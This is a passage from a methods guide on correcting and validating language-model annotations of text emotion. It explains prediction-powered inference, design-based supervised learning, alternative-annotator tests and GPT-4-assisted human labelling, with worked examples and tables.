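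In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model annotation leads to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. If the human annotations are taken as correct, about one in three conclusions was wrong with the best models, and about half with small ones.

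A small random sample of human ratings can correct an average. Suppose a model's valence ratings of 10,000 posts average 2.60. People rate 200 randomly chosen posts, and their ratings are on average 0.25 points higher than the model's ratings of the same posts. The corrected average is

2.60 + 0.25 = 2.85

The standard error combines the chance variation in both numbers. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the differences between human and model ratings have one of 0.55, it is

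√(0.9²/10,000 + 0.55²/200) ≈ 0.04

The 95% interval is about 2.77 to 2.93. Without the correction, it would be 2.58 to 2.62, which is much narrower but far from the right answer. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the 200 human-rated posts, so having the model rate another 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method also works for other statistics, such as the slope of a regression, and doesn't require the model to be accurate. But people must rate a random sample of the same collection. If they rated only the most emotional posts, the average difference between their ratings and the model's could be wrong for the rest.

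The corrected average is more precise than the average of the human ratings alone only if the model's ratings follow the human ones closely enough. The next table gives the standard error of the average for the same 10,000 posts, assuming the human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Method | r = .79 | r = .45 |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of 200 posts, no model | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Model's average plus the correction | 0.040 | 0.061 |
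| Model's ratings with the best weight | 0.031 | 0.044 |

With an r of .45, the simple correction is worse than using the human ratings alone, because the model's ratings are widely spread and poorly ordered, which adds variation. A later version of the method therefore weights the model's ratings, in effect multiplying them by the regression slope used in calibration, so that they still help a little. For arousal, thousands of model ratings will probably add little to what the human sample provides.

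Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the correction to each text. If people haven't rated a text, it keeps the model's rating. If they have, the corrected rating is

model rating + (human rating − model rating) / π

where π is the probability that the text was chosen for human rating. In the example, π is 200/10,000, or 0.02. A post that the model rates 2.6 and people rate 2.8 therefore gets 2.6 + 0.2/0.02, or 12.6. That is impossible as a valence rating, but the corrected ratings of all 10,000 posts still average 2.85, and a researcher can use them in a regression. The method also allows people to rate some kinds of text more often than others, as long as the researcher knows each text's probability of selection. The full method trains a further model to improve the initial ratings before correcting them.

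Comparing two groups requires human ratings of a random sample from each, because the model's error may differ between them. In Shapouri's comparison of headlines, the smallest difference was 0.14 points on a nine-point scale. Suppose people rated 200 headlines in each group, and the differences between human and model ratings had a standard deviation of 1.1 points (equivalent to 0.55 on a five-point scale). The margin of error for the corrected difference would be about 0.22 points, so a difference of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take more than 900 human-rated headlines per group.

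Correction widens the confidence interval, which makes small but real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods reduced false findings but missed more real effects.

### When a model can replace a human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to test whether a model would do as well as one more human rater, which a correlation doesn't directly show. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or the omitted rater is closer to the others.

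Suppose three people rate a sentence 2, 3 and 3, and the model rates it 2.8. The test leaves out the person who gave the 2 and compares that person's rating and the model's with the other two ratings, which are both 3. The model is 0.2 points away and the person is 1 point away, so the model wins on this sentence. A tie counts as a win for both. The test repeats this for all sentences and calculates how often each of them wins.

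Model ratings are cheaper, so the model can win slightly less often than a human rater, by a margin that the researcher chooses, and still pass. Calderon and colleagues used margins of 0.1 for online workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The researcher runs a significance test for each rater to see whether the model stays within the margin, and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it stays within the margin for at least half of the raters.

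The study tested six models on ten datasets, none of which contained valence or arousal ratings. In the closest dataset, people guessed how many stars, from 1 to 5, went with a restaurant review. GPT-4o's answers correlated with the human average at .80, and it beat nine of the ten raters. On ratings of news summaries, no model passed with instructions alone, but two passed with four examples in the prompt.

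For numerical ratings, Calderon and colleagues proved that a model which always gave the mean human rating would win or tie against every rater on every text. A model can therefore score well on the test by staying close to the human ratings, without distinguishing the texts. On the news summaries, Mistral 7B's ratings correlated with human ones at only .12 but were at least as close to the other raters as the person left out in 62% of cases. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at .54 but were at least as close in only 48% of cases. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some ratings being much more common than others, as they are in EmoBank. Anyone who runs the test on mostly neutral sentences should also report the correlation with human ratings.

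The original test needs raters who have judged many of the same texts, but online workers often rate only a few each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws three human ratings for each text and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and calculates alpha again. It repeats both steps on several hundred bootstrap samples. By default, the model passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha) in at least 95% of the samples. EmoBank has an alpha of .34 for valence, so alpha could fall by up to about .07.

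About 100 texts were often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, a model passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. The result depended mostly on the dataset. All the models passed on restaurant reviews, and none did on a dataset about persuasion. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only if human alpha is at least .2, since even random answers can pass when alpha is below .1. EmoBank's arousal ratings have an alpha of .25, barely above the .2 minimum.

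A model that passes still needs the correction described in the previous part, because it can have a consistent error. Neither test can find errors that the model shares with the human raters.

### Using models to help human raters

Models can also help human annotators instead of replacing them. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten a list of 30 emotion labels for each Reddit comment by removing those that clearly didn't apply. Three groups of 29 online annotators then labelled the same comments, each group using either the full list, the shortened list or a fixed list of 11 labels.

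| | 11 labels | 30 labels | Shortened by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per comment | 18.0 | 25.0 | 17.4 |
| Comments where annotators felt restricted | 33.5% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Overlap between two annotators' labels (0 to 1) | .29 | .20 | .28 |

The shortened lists were about as quick to use as the fixed list and felt much less restrictive. They also kept about 90% of the labels that annotators chose from the full list. But annotators could not choose the other 10%, and GPT-4 may repeatedly remove the same emotions. Annotators' choices also overlap more when they have fewer labels, so the higher overlap doesn't show that their labels were better.

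GPT-4 can also flag doubtful human labels. Niu and colleagues removed every training comment for which GPT-4 and the human annotators had no label in common, which left 16,592 of about 42,000. They then compared BERT fine-tuned on the remaining comments with BERT fine-tuned on the full set. Training on the filtered comments raised the F1 score from .578 to .620 on test comments filtered the same way, but lowered it from .472 to .442 on all test comments. Filtering removes ambiguous comments along with mislabelled ones, so the filtered test set is easier and favours the model trained on filtered comments.

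In their earlier study, Niu and colleagues trained BERT directly on GPT-4's labels. The table gives F1 scores for three sets of test labels.

| Training labels | Human test labels | GPT-4 test labels | Mixed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | .486 | .304 | .392 |
| GPT-4 | .343 | .517 | .524 |
| Human, kept only where GPT-4 agreed | .478 | .367 | .430 |

On both the human and the GPT-4 test labels, the version trained on labels from the same source did best. The mixed set, which Niu and colleagues regard as the most reliable, has 405 comments. For 217, the human and GPT-4 labels overlapped, and the researchers picked one at random. For the other 188, they used the label that new judges had preferred, which was usually GPT-4's. The mixed set therefore favours the version trained on GPT-4's labels.

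Niu and colleagues call these uses preliminary and tested them only on emotion labels. With valence or arousal, showing raters a suggested number could pull their answers towards it, so a researcher should first have some people rate the same texts without the suggestion and compare the results.
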